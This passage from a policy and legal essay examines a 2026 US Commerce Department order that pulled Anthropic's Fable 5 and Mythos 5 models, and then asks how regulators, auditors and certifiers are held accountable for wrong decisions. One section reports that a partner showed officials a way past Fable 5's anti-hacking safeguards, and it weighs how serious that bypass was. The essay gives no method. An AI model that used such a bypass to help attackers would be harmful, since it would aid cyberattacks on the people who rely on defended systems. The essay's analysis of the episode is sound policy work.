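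Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two models shared an underlying system, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive security work. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

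Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model to any country or giving access to any foreign person, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The requirement applied "until further notice", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality on the spot, so it shut off both models for everyone.

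Anthropic's engineers then met officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff. Fable 5 stayed blocked even though it had more safeguards. Anyone could sign up for Fable 5, whereas the organisations approved for Mythos 5 ran or defended critical infrastructure. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on standards and releases, and he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) found it unclear how the company had resolved the government's concerns.

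On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and the public got Fable 5 back the next day. He announced that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. Four weeks earlier, the president had signed an order that disclaimed any requirement for approval.

### How serious was the bypass?

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the government's side, which Rozenshtein sets beside Anthropic's. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both the government and Anthropic had shown officials a way past Fable 5's safeguards. He considered the danger grave, and compared what the model could do without those safeguards to an operable cyber weapon. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. The government then reluctantly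 turned to export controls because the company had put its product ahead of safety. Lutnick's letter also cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Such a service wouldn't have to steal a public model, since an account under a false name might be enough to use it.

Anthropic agreed that there was a bypass but called it narrow. It said the bypass exposed a few minor, known software flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass. By the evening of the order, the government had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic also argued that no developer can yet make safeguards perfect, so a government that recalled a model over every narrow bypass would stop all new releases.

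By 30 June Anthropic had tested its claim and found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every other model Anthropic tried could do that too, including its own small Haiku 4.5. The company nevertheless trained a new filter, which it says stops the reported bypass more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless requests.

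Anthropic's tests are the best public evidence on how serious the bypass was, but the company has a great deal of money at stake, and outsiders can't repeat the tests without seeing the original report. The government has published no competing evidence. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's specialists had a high opinion of safeguards that its Secretary had judged inadequate, although strong safeguards can still have one serious flaw.

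Two days after the government imposed the restrictions, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked it to lift them. They had expertise in how defenders use such models, but they could not assess evidence that the government had not disclosed.

It is harder to establish whether Anthropic refused to act. If it turned down a request after a week of talks, that would support Sacks's account. But if officials first called on the Friday afternoon and sent the letter at 5:21, the company hardly had time to refuse.

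### Amazon's part

Gold reports that the trusted partner was Amazon. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, supplies much of its computing power and sells access to its models, so it stood to lose money if Fable 5 went offline. That makes its warning more credible than the same warning from a rival would be. But Amazon also builds its own AI models and does a lot of business with the government, and outsiders can't tell how much any of these interests affected what it reported or to whom.

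Amazon did roughly what a licensed verifier would do under the FRONTIER Act. It tested a model and thought it had found a danger, and the government heard about it. But nobody had licensed Amazon for the task or told it what counted as a serious fault, and it did not have to explain its findings to the millions of people who lost the model.

Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale for bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. If Anthropic's tests are right, the June bypass would score low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same things. Officials could use such a scale to explain why they acted against one model and not another, but for now the companies whose models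 would be scored are writing it.

### Is using a model over the internet an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. It takes effect at once, without a draft rule or public comments. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce keeps these letters confidential and has sent them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. The letter to Anthropic was unusual because it covered every foreigner in the world.

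Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power. The second is a regulation on goods that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. That regulation does not seem to apply to a software developer in Toronto.

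The deeper dispute is over what Anthropic was exporting. A trained model consists of weights, the billions of numbers someone would need to run a copy. Sending the weights abroad looks like an export, but Fable 5's users never receive them. They send a question to a server and get an answer back.

The Commerce Department did not treat the remote use of software as an export in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website. Rozenshtein adds that the House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access. The House would have had little reason to do so if Commerce already had that power.

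The order also covered foreigners inside the United States. Under the regulations, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a question releases neither technology nor source code. The Commerce Department itself explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology is not a release of it.

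Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can ask a model an enormous number of questions and train a copy on the answers, a practice called distillation that Anthropic has often complained about. The Harvard Law Review essay responds with an older example. A skilled engineer can, with much work, reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the regulations don't count giving a foreigner the runnable version as releasing the source code. Rozenshtein suggests another argument for the government, that an answer might itself be controlled technology if someone needed it to build a cyber weapon. That could justify blocking dangerous answers, but Lutnick's letter blocked the whole model, including uses such as help with school essays.

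This dispute matters even if election is enough, because voters elect Congress as well as the president, and Congress decides how much power the Secretary of Commerce has. If remote access is not an export under the statute, Lutnick lacked a democratic mandate for most of his order, even if he was faithfully carrying out the president's wishes. Someone other than the president therefore has to be able to check whether the order stays within the statute.

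### Attempts to question the order

Six days after the letter, four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked what evidence he had, who had evaluated it and whether other models had the same abilities. They also asked when officials first raised the problem with Anthropic, whether the company had a chance to fix it, and who could restore access and on what criteria. They requested answers by 26 June.

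Four members of Congress can't force a Secretary to answer. A committee can issue a subpoena, but the president's party controlled the House committees. In August, Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) was still asking Congress to hold hearings on the affair. Two of the signers, Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, instead introduced the rival FRONTIER and kill switch bills in July.

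Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued the US government on 23 June. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada, and they lost access to Fable 5 at once. CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access* quotes the company's complaint, which called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" on the grounds that a company that falls behind in a fast-moving field can't catch up later.

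Legion had few grounds on which it could win. The 2018 act exempts decisions under it from the usual statute on judicial review of federal agencies, so a challenger generally has to show that the Secretary exceeded his powers or violated the Constitution, not just that he misjudged the danger. Legion did argue that Lutnick had exceeded his powers, but he lifted the controls a week after it sued, and the company dropped its case (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). No judge ruled on whether remote access is an export, so Commerce can use that theory again.

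Anthropic didn't join the suit, although it was already fighting the Pentagon in two courts. It was negotiating with Lutnick to bring its best products back to market, and told reporters it was grateful to the administration for its partnership. A company that needs an official's permission to sell a product has a strong reason not to sue him. This is one reason to let customers challenge such orders too.

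Users abroad had even less recourse. Axios reports that allied countries lost some of their ability to defend against cyberattacks. Business Today's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 ban sparks lawsuit against US Commerce Department* (2026) reports that the shutdown prompted calls in India for AI that no foreign government could switch off. These users would have had a say under the all-affected principle, but they could not vote for the president Lutnick serves under or write to a member of Congress as constituents.

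The order's terms restricted only foreigners, but Americans lost the models too because Anthropic couldn't tell the two groups apart. Lawyers are now advising AI companies to consider checking their users' nationality (e.g. Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). If developers start doing so, a future order might not inconvenience any American customers, and voters would have less reason to object to it.

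### The request about GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 began its partial return, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6. It had planned to open the model to everyone, but at the government's request it first gave access to a small group of partners and shared their identities with officials. Sam Altman called this "bad news", and the company said such a process should not become "the long-term default". The administration had cleared a broad release by 8 July, according to an Axios report cited by the Center for American Progress.

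OpenAI received a request that it could in theory have refused, but it had seen the government take down a competitor's models two weeks earlier. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result de facto licensing, a system in which companies wait for permission that no law requires.

Dean Ball, whose politics are quite different, made a similar criticism of unofficial licensing in June. His prediction that officials would refuse every public release was too pessimistic, since they approved two within a month. His point about the missing safety standard was stronger. Neither company could point to a published test it had passed, so outsiders can't tell whether the models met a standard or the companies negotiated a deal.

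The request was gentler than the order but harder to challenge. A court can set aside an unlawful order, but it has nothing to set aside when a company agrees to a request.

### Five questions about the two decisions

| Question | The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The request about GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorised it? | The Secretary of Commerce, under a disputed reading of a 2018 statute | The administration, with no published legal basis |
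| Who can remove the decision-maker? | The president, at will | The president can dismiss his officials, and voters can replace him |
| Did it come with reasons? | The letter named a general risk but gave no evidence | The government published none |
| Who could overturn it? | The Secretary, Congress by a new law, or a court on narrow grounds | OpenAI could refuse, at its own risk |
| What would follow a mistake? | Nothing fixed in advance | Nothing fixed in advance |

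The order does reasonably well on the first question, if Commerce is right about the statute, and well on the second. It does poorly on the other three. This mix makes it a useful test of whether election is enough.

Voters can't hold an official to account for a decision if they can't find out why he made it. When Americans voted in November, they had no way to know whether Lutnick had prevented a serious cyberattack or shut down a harmless product for 18 days. This weakens the defence that voters will judge the order. Even someone who cares only about democratic control should want officials to give reasons and have their decisions reviewed, because both help elections work.

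Keeping its reasons secret also hurt the government. It had blacklisted Anthropic a few months earlier, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the new order as proof that he had been right to expel the company from the Pentagon. The administration reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. None of this proves that Lutnick acted out of spite, and Amazon's warning gave him a separate reason for concern. But if he did act for good reasons, he can't show it while they remain secret.

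### What has replaced the letters

In early August, officials finished the voluntary framework that the June executive order had called for, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026) reports that the framework tests how well advanced models can hack. The Center for American Progress points out that because the framework is secret, an administration could give one political party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other party's. The Center presents this as a hypothetical, but outsiders would have no way to rule it out.

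The White House accord of 29 September added a second set of voluntary commitments. The six companies that signed it agreed to set up an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They are to have minimum standards for their internal controls by the end of January 2027, and they aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance. The new Super Intelligence Force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation in October.

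None of this would necessarily have prevented the events of June. If Reuters's source was right, Anthropic had already let the government test Fable 5 and received its approval, and Lutnick still sent his letter three days after the launch. The framework and the accord don't take away his power to send another.

Commerce has a more public alternative within export law. Mayer Brown suggests it could describe the worrying technical abilities in a temporary category of its control list, so that every developer would know the limit. Commerce used this category in January 2020 for software that uses AI to analyse satellite images. The rule took effect immediately, and the department invited comments afterwards. A listing would not settle whether remote access is an export, but it would apply the same test to Anthropic and its rivals.

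### Speed, secrecy and an emergency power

Suppose officials learn that anyone with an account can get past a model's safeguards and use it to attack hospitals. Announcing a hearing would alert attackers while the model is still available, and publishing the evidence might teach people how to do it. If officials wait until they are sure, they may well act too late. They can lift a mistaken order within days, but they can't reverse the effects of an attack on an intensive care unit.

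This argument goes back at least to John Locke, who based political power on consent but thought that rulers must sometimes act for the public good "without the prescription of the law", because legislators can't foresee every danger. On this view, Lutnick behaved much as an elected government should. He acted on a credible warning, his officials negotiated almost every day, and he lifted the controls in less than three weeks.

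The argument is strong for the first weekend and gets weaker after that. Once Anthropic had switched Fable 5 off, nobody could use it to attack a hospital, and the government had time to explain itself. It may still have had good reason to keep the details of the bypass secret, but publishing its criteria for restoring access would not have helped an attacker.

American courts have stopped an elected president in an emergency before. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman feared that a strike would cut off steel for the army and ordered his Secretary of Commerce to seize most of the country's mills. No statute allowed it. A judge ruled against him three weeks later, and the Supreme Court agreed within two months of the seizure. Justice Robert Jackson suspected that the founders had left out a general emergency power because such powers tend to "kindle emergencies". Unlike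 Legion, the mill owners also got a ruling that bound later presidents.

The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily. It wants Congress to grant that power but require disclosure, allow challenges in court and perhaps reserve a right to override the decision. The FRONTIER Act already contains much of this, but it was not law in June.

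Lutnick's provisional order would have expired by 27 July. With a time limit, the government must justify continuing the restriction, rather than the developer having to plead for its end. Lutnick would also have had to explain in writing why the danger was too close to give the usual notice, and send the order to congressional committees by 15 June. In fact, the public learned what the letter contained from news reports on 15 and 16 June. He would also have needed to find an imminent catastrophic risk, which he could not honestly have done if Anthropic was right about the bypass.

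Review would have been the weak point, because the controls could have ended before any court judged whether the evidence justified the order. Even if Anthropic had asked for a hearing immediately, the Secretary would have had until 12 July to decide, and the actual controls ended on 30 June.

Congress could fix this without slowing down the first order. It could require a judge to review the evidence within a week, in private if necessary, and decide whether it is strong enough to keep the model offline while a fuller hearing goes ahead. Judges already review classified evidence in surveillance cases. Congress could also let the case continue after the Secretary withdraws the order. Otherwise, an official with a weak case could avoid a ruling by withdrawing the order just before losing, then send the same order to another company.

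## Who answers when an outside body decides wrongly

If the June order against Fable 5 was a mistake, it was an unusually visible one, because people had been using the model for three days and noticed when it disappeared. Most wrongful blocks would stop a model that nobody has used yet. Suppose a regulator blocks a model that would have helped chemists find a treatment for a rare disease. Patients go on dying, but neither they nor their families know that a treatment was possible, so nobody complains. When a wrongful approval ends in disaster, there are victims and a record of who approved the model.

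Drug regulators have known about this imbalance for decades. In 1974 Alexander Schmidt, who ran the US Food and Drug Administration, complained that he could not find a single case of a congressional committee investigating the agency's failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticising an approval were too numerous to count.

People harmed when a regulator blocks a product sometimes organise. In October 1988 AIDS activists demonstrated outside the headquarters of the US Food and Drug Administration to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and the agency soon loosened its rules. The activists knew that they were ill and which drugs they were waiting for, whereas few people know what an unreleased AI model would have done for them. The developer may know, but it also wants the revenue, so the public has reason to discount its complaints.

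A wrongful approval can also stay hidden if nobody misuses the model or if investigators can't tell which model an attacker used. A disaster doesn't prove that the approval was wrong, because a reviewer who accepts a risk of one in a thousand for good reasons will occasionally be unlucky. To judge the reviewer fairly, a forum has to ask what the reviewer knew, or should have found out, when it decided.

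### An invented example

Suppose a model has a probability *p* of causing a disaster that would do harm *H*, and holding it back would deprive the public of a benefit *B*. Approval is right if the expected harm, *p* × *H*, is smaller than *B*, or equivalently if *p* is below *B*/*H*. If *H* is $10 billion and *B* is $100 million, *p* must be below 1%.

The person deciding feels only a share *a* of the harm and a share *b* of the lost benefit, through fees, career, reputation, conscience and anything else that matters to them. They will approve the model if *p* is below *bB*/(*aH*).

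| Decider | *a* | *b* | Highest risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who feels everything the public feels | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| Regulator | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.1% |
| Auditor whom the developer pays | 0.01 | 0.05 | 5% |

The auditor has the equivalent of $5 million at stake in pleasing its client and would lose $100 million in a disaster, so it will accept up to a 5% risk of disaster. The regulator also feels only $5 million of the lost benefit, but it would feel a disaster as a $5 billion loss.

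Suppose one model has a 0.5% chance of causing the disaster and another has a 3% chance. The first has an expected harm of $50 million, so the public would gain from its release, but the regulator blocks it. The second has an expected harm of $300 million, three times its benefit, and the auditor lets it through.

Only the ratio of *b* to *a* affects the limit. A reviewer who bore 5% of both the harm and the lost benefit would set its limit at exactly 1%, though with so little at stake it might not test thoroughly. Punishing the regulator more severely for disasters would therefore make its decisions worse. The auditor needs either a larger penalty for disasters or less to gain from approval. If only $1 million of its income depended on pleasing the developer, its limit would fall from 5% to 1%.

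Raising the penalty works only up to what the auditor can pay. A firm with $50 million in assets can't lose more than that, however large a fine the law allows. If it cared only about money, it would accept a risk of up to 10%.

The example treats *p* as known, though reviewers of frontier models may disagree about it by a factor of a hundred. It also leaves out the reviewer's power to learn more by running another test, and it adds up dollars without accounting for who gains and who dies. A regulator can lift a block next month, but nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded, which is a reason to be more cautious than the formula suggests. But a block may prevent little harm if a competitor is about to release something just as dangerous. The numbers for *a* and *b* are guesses about motives, and a conscientious auditor may refuse a dangerous model even if refusing ruins the firm.

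### What can happen to the decider

Bovens's definition of accountability requires that consequences be possible. These can take quite different forms, and each form deals with some errors better than others.

| Consequence | After a wrongful approval | After a wrongful block |
|---|---|---|
| Damages | Compensate victims, up to what the payer owns or has insured | Hard to win, because few people can prove what they would have gained |
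| Loss of office or licence | Removes a careless reviewer but compensates nobody | The same, if anyone notices the error |
| Reversal of the decision | Helps while the model runs on the developer's servers, but not after people have downloaded it | Restores most of what people lost, except the time |
| Public explanation | Helps other reviewers avoid the error | May be the only way anyone learns that there was an error |

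Liability is personal when the reviewer's own savings are at risk, and institutional when an employer, an insurer or the taxpayer pays the damages. Institutions paid nearly all the money in the cases that follow.

### Regulators

In May 1979 a two-month-old American baby, Kevan Berkovitz, swallowed a dose of oral polio vaccine. Within a month he had polio, which left him almost completely paralysed and unable to breathe without a respirator. A federal agency concluded that the vaccine had caused the disease. His family sued the US government, which had licensed the vaccine and approved the batch his dose came from.

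Americans can sue their federal government for negligence, but not over a "discretionary function". The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States* argued that this exception covered alleged negligence in licensing vaccines and in carrying out safety regulation generally. The argument had some support from an earlier case, *Varig Airlines* (1984), in which victims of aircraft accidents sued the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for certifying planes it had not fully inspected. They lost because the agency's decision to rely on spot checks was a policy choice about how to spend limited resources on safety.

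In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the government's broad argument for immunity. Under the ruling, a judge must first ask whether the official had any choice. If a rule specified exactly what the official had to do, breaking it was not an exercise of discretion. If the official had a choice, the government is immune only if that choice involved a judgment of public policy.

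The Court then applied this test to each of the family's claims. The regulations said that a manufacturer had to submit certain test data before it could get a licence, so officials who issued one without the data could not claim immunity. The same was true if they had never determined whether the vaccine met the safety standards, or had found that it didn't and licensed it anyway. If they had checked and got the answer wrong, immunity depended on whether checking involved policy judgment or only science, and the Court left that to the trial judge. The Court also allowed the family's claim that officials had a policy of testing every batch and stopping any that failed, but had knowingly released a bad one. The Court was deciding only whether the family could sue, so it had to assume that the allegations were true.

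A statute on frontier models would produce the same division. An official who had to weigh a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk would be exercising policy judgment, so people harmed by a bad approval would probably have no claim. But if the statute required the results of a particular biological test before any approval, an official who approved a model without them would expose the government to damages. Legislators who want victims to be able to sue therefore have to write specific duties into the law, even though these go out of date fastest.

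Officials hardly ever pay damages themselves. Since 1988 a federal law has made the United States the defendant when someone sues over a federal employee's ordinary negligence at work. Officials more often lose their jobs. After the German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 with €1.9 billion missing, the finance minister replaced the head of BaFin, the financial regulator. Investors who sued BaFin lost, because under German law it supervises companies only in the public interest and owes individual investors no duty.

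A company that is wrongly blocked usually gets the decision reversed at best. In 2001 the European Commission, which now enforces the AI Act, prohibited the French company Schneider Electric from keeping its rival Legrand. A court annulled the decision a year later because the Commission had not given Schneider a proper chance to answer one of its objections, but Schneider went on to sell Legrand. It then claimed €1.7 billion in damages, and the EU's highest court let it recover only part of the cost of taking part in the Commission's second review. The delivery company UPS won the annulment of another merger ban, sued for a similar sum and lost in the General Court in 2022. A developer whose model the Commission wrongly withdrew could expect the same difficulty, and its customers would have an even weaker claim.

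### Auditors and rating agencies

Private reviewers don't have a regulator's immunity, but they may still pay little when they decide wrongly. S&P paid $1.375 billion in 2015 to settle government claims about its ratings of mortgage investments before the 2008 crash, and Moody's paid nearly $864 million two years later. These are large sums, but both companies still dominate the market. Scholl points out that the penalties came about a decade late and never threatened the firms' survival. By then, an executive who approved a bad rating in 2005 might well have retired.

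Prager Metis, which audited the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, faced a much smaller penalty. The SEC (2024), which regulates US securities markets, alleged that the firm had falsely claimed in two audit reports to have met professional standards. It also alleged that the firm had not properly considered whether it was competent to audit FTX and had failed to understand the risk in the exchange's relationship with Alameda Research, a hedge fund that FTX's chief executive also controlled. Investors lost billions. Prager Metis agreed to pay $745,000 over the FTX audits without admitting the allegations.

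Prager Metis also agreed to hire an independent consultant and accept limits on taking new audit clients. Such limits can hurt a firm more than a fine. Germany's audit regulator fined EY only €500,000 over its audits of Wirecard, but barred its German firm from taking on new listed companies for two years.

The SEC also objected to clauses in Prager Metis's contracts for more than 200 audits, reviews and examinations, which required clients to cover certain losses the firm suffered. It treated these indemnity clauses as a breach of the rules on independence. In the invented example, such a promise would reduce the auditor's *a*, because the client would pay for some of the harm. A law that makes AI verifiers liable would have to stop developers from quietly agreeing to cover that liability.

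Losing every client is the harshest penalty for an audit firm, and it can be as hard to correct as a wrongful approval. Arthur Andersen's clients left it in 2002 after it shredded documents about Enron, the failed energy company it audited. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. By the time the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, the firm, which had employed about 85,000 people, had almost ceased to exist. Scholl says governments have since chosen not to destroy other large accounting firms, because too few would be left. A government that had licensed only two or three AI verifiers would have the same reason to be lenient.

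### TÜV Rheinland and the breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, had approved PIP's quality management system. That approval gave the implants the European CE mark, which the Spanish news agency EFE says made it possible to sell them in more than 60 countries. The fraud came to light in March 2010, and sixteen years later courts were still deciding what the certifier owed.

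TÜV Rheinland regards itself as one of PIP's victims. Its *PIP breast implants* (2023) explains that the company's job was to certify PIP's quality system, that it never tested the implants, and that PIP gave its auditors false documents and hid the unapproved gel. French criminal courts convicted PIP's managers of defrauding the certifier and sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison.

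The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that a certifier has no general duty to monitor a manufacturer, but must take all necessary steps once there are signs that a device may not meet the requirements (Wery, 2017, *Dispositif médical non conforme*). The French courts therefore had to decide whether TÜV Rheinland had overlooked such signs.

The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence thought it had. The court pointed to an obvious mismatch, over several years, between the amount of gel PIP had bought from its only authorised supplier and the number of implants it had made (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, 2021). It said that auditors who noticed this would have had to investigate further, and that unannounced visits would have exposed the fraud. The Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest court for civil cases, added that PIP had bought none of the authorised gel at all in 2004, and that the purchases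 were recorded in accounts the auditors could see. It also faulted auditors from the certifier's French subsidiary for playing down the problems they found, recommending that PIP keep its certificate, and growing steadily closer to the company.

TÜV Rheinland has paid out, or faced orders to pay, in several stages:

- In 2013 the commercial court in Toulon ordered it to pay €53 million to six distributors and 1,600 implant users, according to DW's *French court rules against regulator TUV Rhineland*. It had already paid victims €5.8 million, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported, when the appeal court in Aix cleared it in 2015.
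- The highest court threw out that acquittal in October 2018, as Reuters' *Top court rules against German certifier in French breast implant case* (2018) describes. In the separate 2021 case, the appeal court ordered payments of €3,000 each to more than 13,000 women, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021), or about €39 million in all.
- In early 2023 a group of 13 women won an average of €16,555 each, their lawyers told Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023).
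- On 29 January 2026 the Toulon court awarded 371 women between €6,000 and €47,000 each. EFE reports that earlier French orders had been advances, while these awards were final. The women's lawyer expects more such rulings over the next two years.

Even the rulings by France's highest court in May 2023 were open to different interpretations. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that they had definitively confirmed the certifier's responsibility, while TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) emphasized that the judges had overturned all or part of several appeal judgments and sent the matter to a court in Lyon.

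Courts in other countries disagreed with the French courts. By TÜV Rheinland's count, German courts dismissed claims against it in more than 240 decisions, and courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain did the same. A woman's compensation could therefore depend on where she sued. But France's highest court also allowed claims from outside the EU for harm caused by the certifier's failures, because it held that the CE mark inspires trust there too. Courts can sometimes give people abroad a remedy that they could not get by voting. Of the 371 women in the 2026 ruling, 341 were British and one was Colombian.

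A verifier of AI models could face a similar dispute. Suppose a developer conceals bad test results, but its computing bills show far more testing than its report describes. Under the Court of Justice's rule, the verifier would have to ask about the bills, though it wouldn't have to routinely search every server.

### Company employees acting for the regulator

Before Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017, the FAA let Boeing employees carry out much of the certification on its behalf. The employees' legal duty was to the agency, but Boeing paid them and managed their careers. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty sensor reading.

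Investigators for a House committee obtained a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents in this delegated role reported undue pressure. They also learned that a pilot in a 2012 simulator test took more than ten seconds to react when MCAS activated by mistake, and that the result would have been catastrophic. Several of the delegated employees knew about the test, but none told the FAA.

After the first crash, the FAA estimated in December 2018 that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and grounded it only after the second crash, when most other countries had already done so. The House committee made the estimate public a year later. Officials had to explain it at a televised hearing, but under *Varig* the victims' families would have had great difficulty winning damages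 from the agency.

None of the delegated employees is known to have paid damages or gone to prison for approving the design. The main consequences were changes to the delegation arrangement. In November 2019 the FAA took back from Boeing the task of issuing the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX, and it began returning part of that work only in September 2025. Congress changed the law in 2020 to give the FAA more control over who may act for it and to penalise managers who interfere with those people. Penalising managers seems more useful than suing an engineer who was afraid to speak up, because the managers' conduct was a large part of the problem.

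### Expert advisers

Members of an expert panel seldom face any penalty, because the officials they advise make the decision. A case in Italy was an exception. Members of a government commission on major risks met in L'Aquila in March 2009 after months of small tremors. Six days later an earthquake killed more than 300 people there. Prosecutors argued that the experts had assessed the danger carelessly and reassured residents who would otherwise have spent the night outdoors. In October 2012 a judge convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison.

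The commission's president resigned in protest the next day. In 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six scientists. It upheld the conviction of the official who had publicly given the reassurance, but reduced his sentence. The outcome usefully distinguished an adviser's assessment from an official's statement to the public, but the scientists spent two years facing prison before they were acquitted.

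### International bodies

In October 2010 cholera broke out in Haiti, probably because sewage from a base of UN peacekeepers from Nepal had got into a river. It infected about 820,000 people and killed nearly 10,000. A 1946 treaty gives the UN immunity from lawsuits but also requires it to provide another way to settle private claims. When victims asked for compensation, the UN refused to consider their claims because doing so would mean reviewing political and policy matters.

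The victims sued in New York, arguing that the UN could not keep its immunity if it refused to set up the alternative the treaty required. A federal appeals court ruled against them in August 2016, holding that the immunity did not depend on the UN keeping this promise, and no court ever decided what the UN owed them. In December 2016, the secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, gave Haitians a public explanation and an apology, six years late, and announced a plan to raise $400 million, part of it for the victims. Governments contributed only a small fraction of the money.

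The International Finance Corporation, the arm of the World Bank that lends to businesses, has less protection. In 2008 it lent $450 million towards a coal-fired power station in India. Local fishermen and farmers said the plant had damaged their water, air and fisheries, and the corporation's own complaints office criticised its supervision of the project. When they sued, the corporation claimed complete immunity. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the US Supreme Court held by seven votes to one that such organisations have only the same immunity as foreign governments, which doesn't cover certain commercial activity.

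The fishermen still lost. When the case went back to the lower courts, they held that it concerned what had happened in India, not commercial activity in the United States, and the Supreme Court declined to hear it again in 2022.

*Jam* would help the victims of a world AI agency's mistakes even less. Certifying a country or blocking a model looks like an act of government, not commerce, so the agency would probably be immune even under the narrower rule, and its founding treaty could give it complete immunity anyway. Some immunity makes sense because a powerful member state could otherwise use its own courts to punish the agency for an unwelcome finding. But governments could also use the treaty to create a claims tribunal for victims, with its own budget and judges whom the agency can't dismiss. The UN's treaty promised a remedy, but that promise was not enough in Haiti.

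### Trustees

Trustees must serve the trust's purpose and not themselves, which is called the duty of loyalty, and they must take reasonable care. In a family trust, the children who should receive the money can sue a trustee who wastes it. For a charity, an attorney general usually brings the suit. For Anthropic's trust, only the company itself and certain groups of shareholders can enforce these duties.

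Someone with a right to sue might still get nothing from the trustees. Delaware law allows a trust's founding document to excuse trustees from liability for anything short of wilful misconduct. If Anthropic's agreement does so, a trustee who carelessly failed to read a warning about a dangerous model would owe no damages.

The directors the trust elects are easier to sue, but not for the benefit of people the model hurts. After the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing shareholders sued the company's directors for having no proper system for overseeing aircraft safety. The case settled in 2021 for $237.5 million. Insurers paid the money to Boeing rather than to the passengers' families, because in law the directors had wronged the company.

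Directors can also lose their seats without any finding that they decided wrongly, as most of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman did within days. Angry employees and investors can react faster than a court, but nobody requires them to hear both sides, and their reaction depends on whether the decision hurts them. A board that allowed the release of a dangerous model might face no revolt until the harm appeared.

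### Does liability make reviewers timid?

Judges have long worried that the threat of lawsuits makes officials timid. In 1949 Learned Hand, a prominent American appeals judge, ruled against a man who had sued officials for holding him for years as an enemy alien, although he said he was French. Hand admitted that it would be monstrous to deny a remedy against officials who had acted from spite. But he thought that exposing all other officials to trials would "dampen the ardor of all but the most resolute, or the most irresponsible".

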